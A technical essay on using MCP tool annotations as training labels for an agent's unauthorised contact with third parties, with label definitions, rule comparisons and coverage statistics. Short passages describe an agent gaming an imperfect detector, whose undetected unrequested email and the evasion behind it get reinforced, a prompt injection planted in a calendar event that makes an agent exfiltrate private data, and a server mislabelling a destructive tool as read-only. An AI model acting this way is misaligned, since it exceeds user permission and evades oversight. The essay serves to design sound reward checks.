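# Side-effect annotations on agent tools as training labels for third-party contact

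## Tool annotations, contact with outsiders and training rewards

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, for example by searching a database, moving a calendar entry or sending a message. It does each of these by calling a *tool*, a function that it invokes by name with inputs. Many tools also have *annotations*, optional fields in which the tool's author declares how the tool behaves, for example that it only reads data or may delete something. Applications use annotations mainly to decide when to ask the user for permission.

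People who train agents might also use the same fields. An agent working on a task may write to a shop, a colleague of the user or a stranger, and a developer who wants to reward or penalise that behaviour needs an automatic way to detect it. If the annotations already mark the tools that reach outsiders, the training process could look the answer up there. The annotations would have to meet a stricter standard than for a permission dialog, and whether they do is an empirical question.

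The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard by which programs offer tools to AI applications. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the standard's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though such counts include automated installs.

### From the model to the server and back

The *host* is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The *server* is the program that supplies the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's remote systems. The host creates a *client* for each server, a component that carries messages only to that server.

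Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a supplier that Thursday suits for a delivery. Before the model can do anything about it, the client sends the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a machine-readable description of every tool it offers. Such a description is a tool schema. An illustrative one for sending email, on the pattern of the examples in *Add documentation for tool annotations*, an early addition to MCP's documentation, could look like this:

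```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
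    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` block specifies the inputs a call must contain, and software can check a call against it, but nothing comparable checks the annotations in the last block. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool definitions, makes annotations optional, so an author could delete all four lines and still have a valid tool.

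The host merges the schemas from all its servers into one list and gives the model access to it. The model then produces a call with the name `send_email` and values for the address, subject and body. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host intercepts the call, finds the client for the right server and passes the call on as a `tools/call` request. It may ask the user first. The server hands the message to a mail service and returns a result, typically a line of text such as "Message sent" or an error. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model continues.

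In this exchange, the annotations appear only in the reply to `tools/list`. The call carries a name and arguments, and the result carries content. A note to the user's own address and a note to the supplier therefore have the same `openWorldHint`, which the tool's author set once for the whole tool.

The division of labour also limits what each program can observe. MCP's designers wanted servers to receive only the context they need, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation history with the host. The mail server therefore cannot tell whether the user asked for the message. The host has the user's request and the arguments of the call, but it has only the returned text to show what happened on the server, unless somebody records the effects separately. Judging that an agent contacted somebody without permission requires both the host's evidence of what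 the user permitted and evidence of what happened on the server.

### The four hints and their defaults

MCP defines four true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, plus a `title` for display. The table gives their meanings and defaults from the November 2025 schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025), with an example of how a host could respond.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Example of a host's response |
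|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; when false, it only adds | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities; when false, its domain is closed | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

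`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything or have further effects when called again. The schema illustrates `openWorldHint` with a web search tool, whose world is open, and a memory tool, whose world is closed.

For `send_email`, three of the values are easy to set. Sending changes something, a second call sends a second copy, and the recipient could be anyone with an address. `destructiveHint` is harder. The schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and the example uses false because an email adds a message without deleting anything. But the coding guide in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how servers and hosts handle approval for destructive tools, counts sending and publishing as destructive because the effect is hard to undo. Careful annotators could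 therefore disagree about this value even for such a simple tool.

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If an author writes no annotations, a host should assume that the tool modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. In a permission dialog, this caution adds one click for the user. It is a bigger problem in training labels, because an unannotated calculator would get the same `openWorldHint` as a mail tool, and the labels would not record which author had set the value and which had left it blank. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 26.0% of 98,291 tools had no annotations at all.

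The hints entered the standard with the revision of 26 March 2025, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025), and have been stable since. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which covers the large revision of 28 July 2026, lists no change to any of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, counts six independent proposals for change and sets up an interest group to consider them and whether the four existing hints serve authors adequately. The group can recommend changes but cannot make them.

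### What a flag is worth if nobody can trust it

Reviewers disagreed about how to use the hints even before the standard included them, according to *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, went further and said clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title and "especially the ones that describe operational properties".

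A malicious server's developer can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and a host that believes the hint will skip the dialog that would have protected the user. But if hosts disregard hints from servers they don't trust, the hints help only where trust already exists, and a host's developer who trusts a server well enough may have other ways to find out what its tools do.

As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Everyone could accept this wording, but it left Spahr-Summers's question to each client's developers. Most have not answered it in much detail. According to Hungerford and colleagues, clients generally trust any server the user has installed and draw no finer distinctions.

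By March 2026, several new annotations had been proposed, and the same post suggested asking whether each one is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract, and a contract belongs in a layer that can enforce behaviour, such as the authorization system or the runtime. For example, someone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software) instead of a true-or-false field. Hints suit jobs where they are still useful even if some servers get them wrong.

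A hint is enough for a confirmation dialog, at least when there are other safeguards. It seems much less suitable for a training reward. If a developer computes a penalty for outside contact from `openWorldHint` alone, every wrong hint produces a wrong score, and by the March 2026 test this use needs a contract.

There are two reasons to soften that verdict. A developer who builds a training environment can choose the servers, read their code or write them from scratch. This is closer to a company running its own internal servers than to a user installing an unknown one from the internet, so deliberate deception should be a minor problem compared with carelessness and ambiguity. An agent may also learn the right behavior despite some rate of error in its reward, so what matters in practice is how many errors there are and where they occur.

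### Rewards and ground truth

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common approach is to have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare each score with the group's average. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at arranging a repair in a rented flat, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two succeed, the average is 0.5, and training strengthens whatever the agent did in those two attempts, because the algorithm has no information about which step mattered. If both included an email to the landlord that the user had not asked for, emailing the landlord becomes more likely too.

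To discourage this, the developer can subtract 1 whenever the agent contacts an outsider without permission. With perfect detection, both successes drop to 0 and the four attempts tie, so training does not reinforce the unrequested emails. If the detector misses one of the two emails, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt with the undetected email scores 0.75 above the average of 0.25. Training then favours that attempt over the others, and also reinforces whatever helped its email escape detection.

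*Ground truth* is the fact that a reward should track, established independently of the agent's own account of what it did. For an arithmetic problem, it is the correct answer. For a programming task, it is whether the program works, which developers usually approximate with tests. For outside contact, it is whether a communication from the agent reached a person or organisation other than the one it works for. Engineers also use the phrase more loosely for whatever value their pipeline treats as correct, which makes it easy to forget that somebody had to establish that value.

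An annotation describes a tool in general, and its author writes it before the agent acts. It may be accurate for the great majority of calls, but it is only evidence of what any particular call did. If a developer uses the annotation to label calls for third-party contact, the resulting *declared label* inherits the author's errors and omissions. The developer can instead derive an *observed label* from a record of what the call did.

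### Why a developer would want to label outside contact

Personal agents made contact with outsiders a pressing issue in 2026. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September and opened them to subscribers of its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price drop on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves, and another that helps rearrange volunteers' shifts before an event. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* adds meetings and travel arrangements to these examples. Fortune reported in December, in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", that Dots can send email and buy things from accounts the user has linked.

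Nearly all these errands involve a *third party*, meaning any person or organisation other than the user or organisation the agent works for. The refund goes through a shop and the shifts belong to volunteers. Users want this contact, so an agent trained never to write to anybody would be useless to them. The aim is for the agent to contact third parties when the user's request or a standing permission covers it, and otherwise hold back. In OpenAI's refund example, sending the shop the same message through the same tool would be unauthorised without the approval.

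The reward therefore depends on more than a contact label, but the label comes first because the question of permission arises only if contact took place. Contact is worth singling out from a call's other effects because nobody can reliably recall an email once the recipient has read it, the nuisance falls on someone who never agreed to deal with an agent, and a purchase or promise may bind the user.

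Attackers can also use an agent's outward communication to steal data. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. An attacker who controls some of that content, such as a web page, can plant instructions that lead the model to read private data and send it out. Hungerford and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the instructions were in the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server brought them into the conversation, and a tool for running code on the user's machine carried them out. An agent that had learned to be wary of contacting strangers would offer some resistance to sending the data out, but its wariness shouldn't be the only defense.

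The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and hosts can ask the user to approve each one. But training an agent takes far more attempts than a person could approve, and the prompts tend to disappear after release. According to the March 2026 post, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. With fewer prompts, more depends on the habits the agent acquires in training.

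The developer needs a label for each attempt, produced automatically and in large numbers. People could read the transcripts, but that is slow and expensive. A second model could read them, though it would cost something per attempt and make errors. Engineers could build an environment that records every outgoing message, which takes work for each new tool.

Annotations look very attractive beside these options. Tool authors have already written them for other reasons, at no cost to the developer. They are in fields with fixed names, so a program can read them without interpreting prose, and a single `tools/list` request returns them without running the tool. The census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* recorded all four hints for its 98,291 tools without calling any of them. A first version of the label needs only one line of code, which marks a call as contact if its tool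 is open-world and not read-only. With the schema above, that rule marks every call to `send_email`. Because the tool's author set the values in advance, nothing the agent writes during a task can change a call's label.

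## Defining the label and comparing it with the four hints

Before anyone can count the errors of that one-line rule, they need a definition of contact that two people could apply to the same log with the same result. In outline, *third-party contact* is an effect of a call that delivers a communication from the agent to a third party. "Delivers" and "communication" leave room for argument, so an instruction for annotators needs more detail:

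> A call makes third-party contact if it causes content the agent wrote or chose to reach a person or organisation other than the one the agent works for, or to appear where such a person can read it. An organisation that only processes the content to return a result to the agent is not a recipient.

The label doesn't depend on intention or permission. An agent that emails a customer by mistake has made contact, and so has one that emails a customer because the user asked. It also doesn't matter whether anyone reads the message, because the user has lost control of it either way.

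### Boundary cases

An agent's search for plumbers near the user's flat isn't contact, because although a search company receives the words, its software processes them and returns the list. If this were contact, nearly every research task would count. A web request can still leak data, however. An agent tricked by an attacker's instructions might load a page whose address contains the user's password, which the attacker could then collect from the server's log. That call counts as contact because the attacker is a recipient, even though it looks like an ordinary page load. A developer who worries mainly about leaks should keep a second label for sensitive data leaving the system.

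A draft that nobody sends makes no contact, because the text stays in the user's own account. This is convenient for training, since developers usually want a cautious agent to write a draft and let the user decide whether to send it. If the agent schedules the draft to go out on Friday, the scheduling call makes contact, because delivery follows without any further call. A draft in a folder that the supplier can open also counts as contact.

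A post on a public page, such as a restaurant review or a comment on an open-source project, counts as contact because outsiders can read it, even though it has no particular addressee. If the label excluded these posts, an agent could avoid the penalty by complaining about a shop in public instead of writing to it.

Whether a message to a colleague counts as third-party contact depends on whom the agent works for. If a company runs the agent, the user's colleagues are not third parties because they belong to the same organisation, but they are third parties if the agent works for the user alone. The developer has to settle this for each training environment before labelling anything.

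Colleagues may mind being contacted in either case. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that when staff there connected ChatGPT to the chat service Slack, people disliked getting requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even for work they would gladly have done if the coworker had asked. It therefore seems wise to log the kind of recipient (the user, someone in the same organisation, an outsider) as well as a yes or no. The developer can then change who counts as a third party without relabelling everything.

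**A message to another organisation's AI agent** counts as contact. If the agent haggles over a room with a hotel's booking agent, the hotel receives the offer and may hold the user to it, even if no human there reads the exchange. An order placed through a shop's programming interface counts for the same reason. The line between such messages and search queries isn't perfectly sharp. Asking a shop's chatbot for its opening hours could be called a message to the shop or a lookup. Treating it as contact is simpler because the annotator doesn't have to judge how important the question was, but treating it as a lookup is defensible if every annotator does the same.

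Creating a calendar event counts as third-party contact if the agent lists a supplier as a guest and the calendar service emails the supplier an invitation. The agent didn't write the email, but it chose the title, time and guest, and its call caused the email to be sent. The same call with no guests is not contact. An automatic label could easily miss this case because the tool's name and main purpose concern the user's own calendar.

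### What each hint has to do with contact

`readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool changes state. A sent message adds data to the recipient's mailbox, so a tool author who follows the definition strictly can't mark a tool that sends mail as read-only. *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the Model Context Protocol's C# SDK documentation, rules out creating, updating or deleting data "in any system" for read-only tools. *Plugins*, OpenAI's guidelines for its plugin directory, requires developers to present anything that sends data outside the current boundary as a write action.

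A correct value of true is therefore good evidence that a tool makes no contact, except for page-fetching tools that can send data out in a web address. A value of false is much weaker evidence of contact, because saving a private note and writing to a journalist both change state. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, its instructions for developers who submit a server to that directory, weaken this evidence further by including writing logs among the actions that make a tool not read-only. Taken literally, that rule would prevent any lookup tool whose server logs requests from being labeled read-only.

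For an email, `destructiveHint` is false on the plain MCP wording, because sending only adds a message. In OpenAI's *Reference*, a tool is destructive if it may delete or overwrite user data, which also excludes email. But OpenAI's review requirements add messages and transactions that nobody can undo, which includes email. Even this wider definition is a poor fit for a contact label, because it puts an email in the same class as a deleted file, and a tool's author could reasonably exclude a public comment because the agent can remove it later.

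`idempotentHint` barely indicates whether a tool contacts a third party. For example, a tool that sends a reminder only once, no matter how often the agent calls it, is idempotent but still contacts the recipient.

The remaining hint, `openWorldHint`, is the only one of the four that describes what is at the other end of a call. It comes closest to the definition, but it covers traffic in both directions, such as strangers' text coming in through a web search and the agent's text going out in an email. The March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog says the hint covers where a tool reaches and what its output might carry back. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, objects that it merges the inbound and outbound risks.

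In practice, many of the tools that `openWorldHint` covers are lookups. In the census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 39.9% of all tools were marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, the most common combination of values. A label based on `openWorldHint` alone would mark all of these tools as contact. Most of them use one publisher's template, and without that publisher the share falls to 7.3%.

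### Competing readings of "open world"

MCP's phrase, an "open world" of external entities, requires that the entities be external and that the set of them be open. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# emphasizes openness, describing an open world as an unpredictable or dynamic set of entities and a closed one as well defined. By that reading, a tool that can write only to the company's outside accountant has a closed world, although every successful call contacts a third party.

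"External" is no clearer. The maintainers acknowledge in the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog that its meaning changes with the server's location. The boundary may be the edge of a company's network for one server and the edge of a single computer for another. Outreach, which sells software to sales teams, interprets the word very broadly. Its *Tool Annotations* describes all its tools as open-world because they reach Outreach's own backend. That is a fair reading, but it means the hint can't distinguish one Outreach tool from another.

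OpenAI gives reviewers almost the opposite rule. The value is false for tools limited to a bounded private account or workspace, even if another company hosts that workspace, and true for tools that access the public internet or open-ended external entities. Examples of true include web search as well as messages to external recipients, public posts and form submissions.

OpenAI's other pages do not quite match this. *Define tools* reserves the hint for tools that "can affect public or external systems", and a web search doesn't obviously affect anything. The plugin guidelines apply the hint to tools that interact with external systems, accounts or public platforms, or that create publicly visible content. The word "accounts" could include the user's own mailbox. The reference page applies it to tools that publish content or reach outside the current user's account.

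*ChatGPT App Submission*, a set of instructions for preparing submission paperwork, has the narrowest definition. It defines a tool as open-world only if the tool can change publicly visible internet state or third-party systems, for example by sending emails, opening public tickets or submitting external forms. A search tool is therefore labelled true under the review requirements and false under these instructions, even though the instructions are meant to apply the review's definitions.

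Developers have run into this confusion. On OpenAI's forum, ManuelDario wrote in *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App* that reviewers had rejected his app for the fifth time, partly because its annotations did not appear to match its tools' behaviour. He asked about `get-checkout-link`, a tool that creates or retrieves a payment provider's checkout link for the user's selected plan but places no order and charges nobody. Someone signing as Mark G. recommended setting `openWorldHint` to true because the tool calls an external payment provider, and later extended the advice to anything outside the local sandbox, including any external API. By then ManuelDario had set the hint to true on all his tools.

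Under the definition above, this tool makes no contact, because the payment provider processes a request and returns a link, and the user still decides whether to buy. Mark G.'s advice may well have been sensible for passing review, but a training pipeline that used `openWorldHint` alone would penalise the agent for fetching a link.

Another thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, gives a very different account of `openWorldHint`. Hyunje_kim planned to set the hint to false for a tool that creates a session on the developer's own backend, because all writes stay there. One reply, from someone who used "we" when writing about the review process, agreed that the hint "isn't super well-defined". The reply said the hint is meant for tools whose effects are visible to someone other than the current user. Sending a Slack message would qualify, but updating the user's own daily digest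 would not. This definition is closer to third-party contact than anything in the official pages, but it doesn't distinguish a colleague from an outsider.

The advice on `readOnlyHint` also differs between the two threads. Hyunje_kim proposed setting it to false for a tool that creates a session, and nobody in the thread objected. Mark G. recommended true for ManuelDario's tool, which may also create one. Annotations collected from many servers will probably reflect several of these readings, and the fields don't record which one each author used.

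### Twelve office tools and five rules

The table applies the definition to an imaginary office assistant that works for a company. The hints are values a tool's author might plausibly set based on the tool's main purpose and OpenAI's review rule for `openWorldHint`. The search tool queries one search engine, and the database tool has read-only access to an internal database. The table omits `idempotentHint` because none of the rules below use it.

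| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Can this contact a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web` | true | n/a | true | No |
| `read_inbox` | true | n/a | false | No |
| `create_draft` | false | false | false | No |
| `send_email` | false | false | true | Yes |
| `create_event` | false | false | false | Yes, if the event has outside guests |
| `share_file` | false | false | true | Yes, if the agent shares with an outsider |
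| `post_channel_message` | false | false | false | Yes, if outsiders belong to the channel |
| `comment_on_issue` | false | false | true | Yes, on a public project |
| `query_database` | true | n/a | false | No |
| `run_shell` | false | true | true | Yes, with a command that sends something |
| `http_request` | false | true | true | Yes, for example by submitting a form |
| `browser_click` | false | true | true | Yes, for example on a "Send" button |

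Eight of the twelve tools can contact a third party. The values for `create_event` and `post_channel_message` are arguable, because an author will choose false if they think of a calendar or chat workspace as closed and private, but true if they remember that it can include guests.

A rule can now go wrong by missing a tool that can make contact or by marking one that can't.

| Mark a tool as contact if it is... | Tools marked | Misses | False alarms |
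|---|---|---|---|
| open-world | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| not read-only | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| open-world and not read-only | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| open-world or not read-only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| destructive | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The destructive rule is the worst, since it misses `send_email`. "Not read-only" has the fewest errors, largely because the table contains only one tool that writes privately, `create_draft`. Adding tools to save a note, rename a file, edit a spreadsheet and create a task would raise the errors of "not read-only" from one to five, while "open-world and not read-only" would stay at two. Real office software has many private writes, and an agent that loses reward for each of them may learn to stop taking notes.

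The combined rule also has some precedent in *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026), which describes MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers. Dumbris treats "open-world write tools" as the ones able to communicate externally. When the post was written, MCPProxy stored `openWorldHint` but did not use it to route calls, so the post contains no evidence about how well the rule works.

Both of the combined rule's misses come from the `openWorldHint` values in the table. If `create_event` and `post_channel_message` had set the hint to true, the rule would make no errors on these twelve tools. If every tool author followed Outreach's reading, all twelve would be open-world, the rule would reduce to "not read-only", and its one error would be `create_draft`. If nobody had annotated anything, the defaults would mark all twelve and produce four false alarms. The rule can therefore make between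 zero and four errors on these tools, depending on how tool authors understood the hints and whether they filled them in.

Even accurate hints describe a tool as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular call contacts a third party. The "yes" for `run_shell` is correct, but the combined rule would also mark a `run_shell` call that only lists the files in a folder.

### Proposals for finer fields

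Several people have tried to split `openWorldHint` or add to it. Dumbris describes a March 2026 discussion in the MCP repository, number 2382, that proposes three new fields. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that access or return sensitive data, `egressHint` those that can transmit data outside the system boundary, and `reversibleHint` those with reversible effects.

`egressHint` is clearly the closest to third-party contact. Its examples are sending email, uploading files and publishing content, and it separates these from reading untrusted text. It would still be too broad in one case, because uploading to the company's own cloud storage sends data out without communicating with anyone. It could also be too narrow for a personal agent if "the system boundary" includes the employer's chat workspace and therefore the user's colleagues. A search query transmits data but isn't among the examples,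 so authors would need to agree on whether the examples or the definition takes precedence. `reversibleHint` could help a developer decide the size of a penalty, but a tool can be irreversible without contacting anybody.

The more ambitious trust and sensitivity annotations are proposed in SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. According to Dumbris, it would attach annotations to a tool's responses as well as its definition, with rules for carrying them through a session. For example, once a session has handled sensitive data, its sensitivity level can rise but never fall. This would help a host judge whether a later email is risky, but it wouldn't establish that the email went to an outsider.

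Another part of SEP-1913 looks more useful for the contact label. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the contributor kapil8811 submitted a trial implementation with fields for the destinations of a tool's inputs and outputs, the severity of its outcome, and the sensitivity and attribution of its data. If the input destination field distinguished the user, the user's organisation, a service that only processes the input, and outside readers, a program could read most of the contact label from it. The field would fit the definition better than `egressHint`, which has only two values and doesn't describe the recipient.

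None of this is ready for developers to rely on. Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter lists SEP-1913 as a draft, alongside SEP-1984, a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and SEP-1862, which concerns checks before a call. The trial implementation of SEP-1913 is an open pull request, so the project has not yet accepted the code. `egressHint` is even further from adoption because it comes from a discussion thread. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, even a written SEP remains outside the formal process until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it. In March, Dumbris thought `sensitiveHint` and `egressHint` would probably arrive in a future revision, but the July revision left `openWorldHint` unchanged.

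A developer who controls the training environment doesn't have to wait. MCP tools already have a `_meta` field, which accepts custom keys, and the March post on the Model Context Protocol blog recommends it for metadata that matters only where one organisation runs both the server and the client. Ordinary applications would ignore an unfamiliar key, which is no problem when the only reader is the developer's own training code. The entry for `create_event` might be:

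```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/thirdPartyContact": "depends_on_input"
}
```

`create_draft` would get `never`, and a tool that comments only on public projects would get `always`. Somebody would have to read each tool's code to fill in the value. That would take perhaps an afternoon for twelve tools, but for thousands, most developers would probably start from the hints that tool authors have already published.

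## Collecting the declarations and measuring their coverage

A short program can collect the published hints. Most importantly, it should leave missing values blank. If it fills them with MCP's defaults, nobody can later distinguish the values a server sent from the ones the program added.

### Requesting and storing the tool lists

The program starts from a list of servers, which could be the ones in the training environment or a sample from the official MCP registry, the public directory where developers list their servers. It sends each server a `tools/list` request and saves the whole reply before interpreting any of it. Older servers require an opening handshake before they answer. The July 2026 revision removed that step, according to Model Context Protocol, so the program has to support both for now.

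Servers send long lists in pages, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the part of the specification on reusing earlier replies, does not guarantee that the pages match one another. If the list changes between two requests, the collector may get duplicates or gaps, which it can fix by starting again from the first page. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit reuses a stored reply for as long as the server allows, up to 24 hours, but stores only first pages. A program could therefore combine yesterday's first page with today's second. Setting `cache_mode="refresh"` makes the kit fetch a new copy.

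Each hint has three possible values in storage: true, false and omitted. A record for one tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "com.example/calendar",
  "server_version": "1.4.0",
  "protocol_version": "2026-07-28",
  "collected_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "account": "anonymous",
  "tool": "create_event",
  "readOnlyHint": "false",
  "destructiveHint": "false",
  "idempotentHint": "omitted",
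  "openWorldHint": "omitted",
  "definition_hash": "9f2c..."
}
```

The account matters because a server may offer different tools to different users. The hash is a short fingerprint of the complete tool definition and changes if any part of the definition changes.

Some software can't store a hint as blank. One library for the Rust programming language, described in docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations*, stores each hint as true or false, so it has to convert a blank to one or the other when it reads it. Working from the raw reply avoids this problem.

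The developer applies the defaults last, in a separate column. For the combined rule from the previous section, which marks a tool as contact if it is open-world and not read-only, it helps to see first what the declared values settle by themselves:

| | `openWorldHint` true | `openWorldHint` false | `openWorldHint` omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` true | no contact | no contact | no contact |
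| `readOnlyHint` false | contact | no contact | unknown |
| `readOnlyHint` omitted | unknown | no contact | unknown |

Applying MCP's defaults would label all three unknown records as contact. One of them is the `create_event` record above. Its author declared that the tool writes but left `openWorldHint` blank, so its label would come from the default.

### What a blank is worth as evidence

Suppose that 10% of tools can contact a third party, and that developers who fill in `openWorldHint` set it to true for 90% of those tools and 30% of the others, mostly search tools. Among 1,000 annotated tools, 90 that can contact a third party and 270 that can't would be marked true. An explicit true would therefore raise the probability that a tool can contact a third party from 10% to 25%.

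A blank leaves it at 10% if authors skip the annotations regardless of what their tools do. Once the program fills in the default, both tools have the value true, and the developer can't tell which one was blank. If authors of some kinds of tool skip the field more often than others, a blank carries some information, but the developer can learn that only by keeping blanks separate and checking a sample.

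An explicit value may not be anyone's choice either. In an example from the documentation for PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, the developer sets only the read-only and destructive hints, but the framework produces a schema with all four, setting `idempotentHint` to false and `openWorldHint` to true. A collector would record these two values as explicit, although the framework only filled in MCP's defaults.

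ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools from Harvard, presets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false, the opposite of MCP's defaults, as Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* shows. These presets make sense for database queries, but a tool that writes would inherit them unless its author changed them. Recording the publisher and software kit, where the server identifies them, is therefore worthwhile, because identical hints on every tool from one source probably came from a template.

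### How many tools have annotations

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* contains the largest census of annotations. Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov took a snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. About half offered a remote address, and the rest would have required running someone else's code locally. They sent `tools/list` to all 9,234 remote addresses without logging in. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and most of the others failed to connect. The replies listed 98,291 tools, and the researchers recorded annotations set to false separately from omitted ones.

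At least one hint was present on 74.0% of the tools, and all four were present on 61.7%. One publisher, pipeworx-io, raised both figures by setting every hint on all of its tools, which made up 45.0% of the total. Without them, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint and only 30.3% had all four. More than a fifth of the remaining tools were therefore partly annotated, and the three-by-three table matters for these.

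The published percentages also imply that roughly four in five of pipeworx-io's tools have the census's most common combination of hints, which is typical of lookups. A classifier trained on the raw data would largely learn one company's template.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examines the other half of the registry, servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 JavaScript packages on npm and tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details. Of these, 195 ran, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two were unavailable. The 195 servers that ran listed 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, Afsar had found that 41.5% of tools had none.

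The servers in his sample also annotated either all of their tools (72 of the 194 servers with at least one tool) or none (122). He doesn't conclude that partly annotated servers don't exist, since an earlier run of the study had found four. If annotating is a decision about a whole server, the 2,766 tools represent only about 194 independent decisions. The share of servers without annotations is 63%, plus or minus roughly seven percentage points, which is a wider margin than 2,766 independent decisions would give.

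The lowest coverage figure comes from a sample of popular projects. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ranked GitHub projects by stars, screened them by hand and kept 100 servers, excluding those that generate their tool definitions at runtime. Of the 1,856 tools, 325 (17.5%) used annotations.

| Sample | Tools | No annotations |
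|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without pipeworx-io | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar's hand-picked servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar's random npm packages | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

These figures differ mainly because they come from different samples. The remote sample contains hosted services, often in large families from one publisher, and the npm sample contains packages that may not have been maintained since their release. Afsar attributes the better coverage of his hand-picked set to the reference servers in it, whose developers do annotate. Judging by Shi and colleagues' result, popularity alone doesn't seem to have the same effect, though timing may explain some of the gap. Their search for reported vulnerabilities ran to February 2026, so they may have collected the tool lists months before the other two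 studies.

All these samples are small compared with the total number of available tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces. The annotation counts also aren't weighted by how often each tool is used. A developer needs to know the coverage among the tools an agent will call in training, which requires counting the annotations on those tools directly.

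### Three ways to handle missing values

With MCP's defaults filled in, the combined rule marks all 1,626 unannotated tools in Afsar's sample as possible contact, including any calculators.

*When Neither Side Confirms* estimates how this caution would affect permission prompts. It paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application required approval for any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the paper estimates that this share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that an automatic filter flagged as suspicious and that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

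A user can dismiss an unnecessary prompt, but nobody is there to dismiss an unnecessary penalty during training, so the agent may learn to avoid using a calculator for arithmetic.

The alternatives to using the default are to drop the tool or have somebody review it. Suppose an environment has 100 tools, of which 59 have no annotations, as in Afsar's sample. Suppose also that ten of the 59 can contact a third party and that a reviewer needs 20 minutes per tool, or about twelve tools in an afternoon.

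| Policy for the 59 blanks | Tools left | False alarms | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the default | 100 | 49 | none |
| Drop the tool | 41 | 0 | none |
| Send it for review | 100 | 0, if the reviewer is right | about 20 hours |

None of the three misses a contact among the 59. A developer who reads a blank as "no contact" would miss all ten contacts, which is worse than any of the three.

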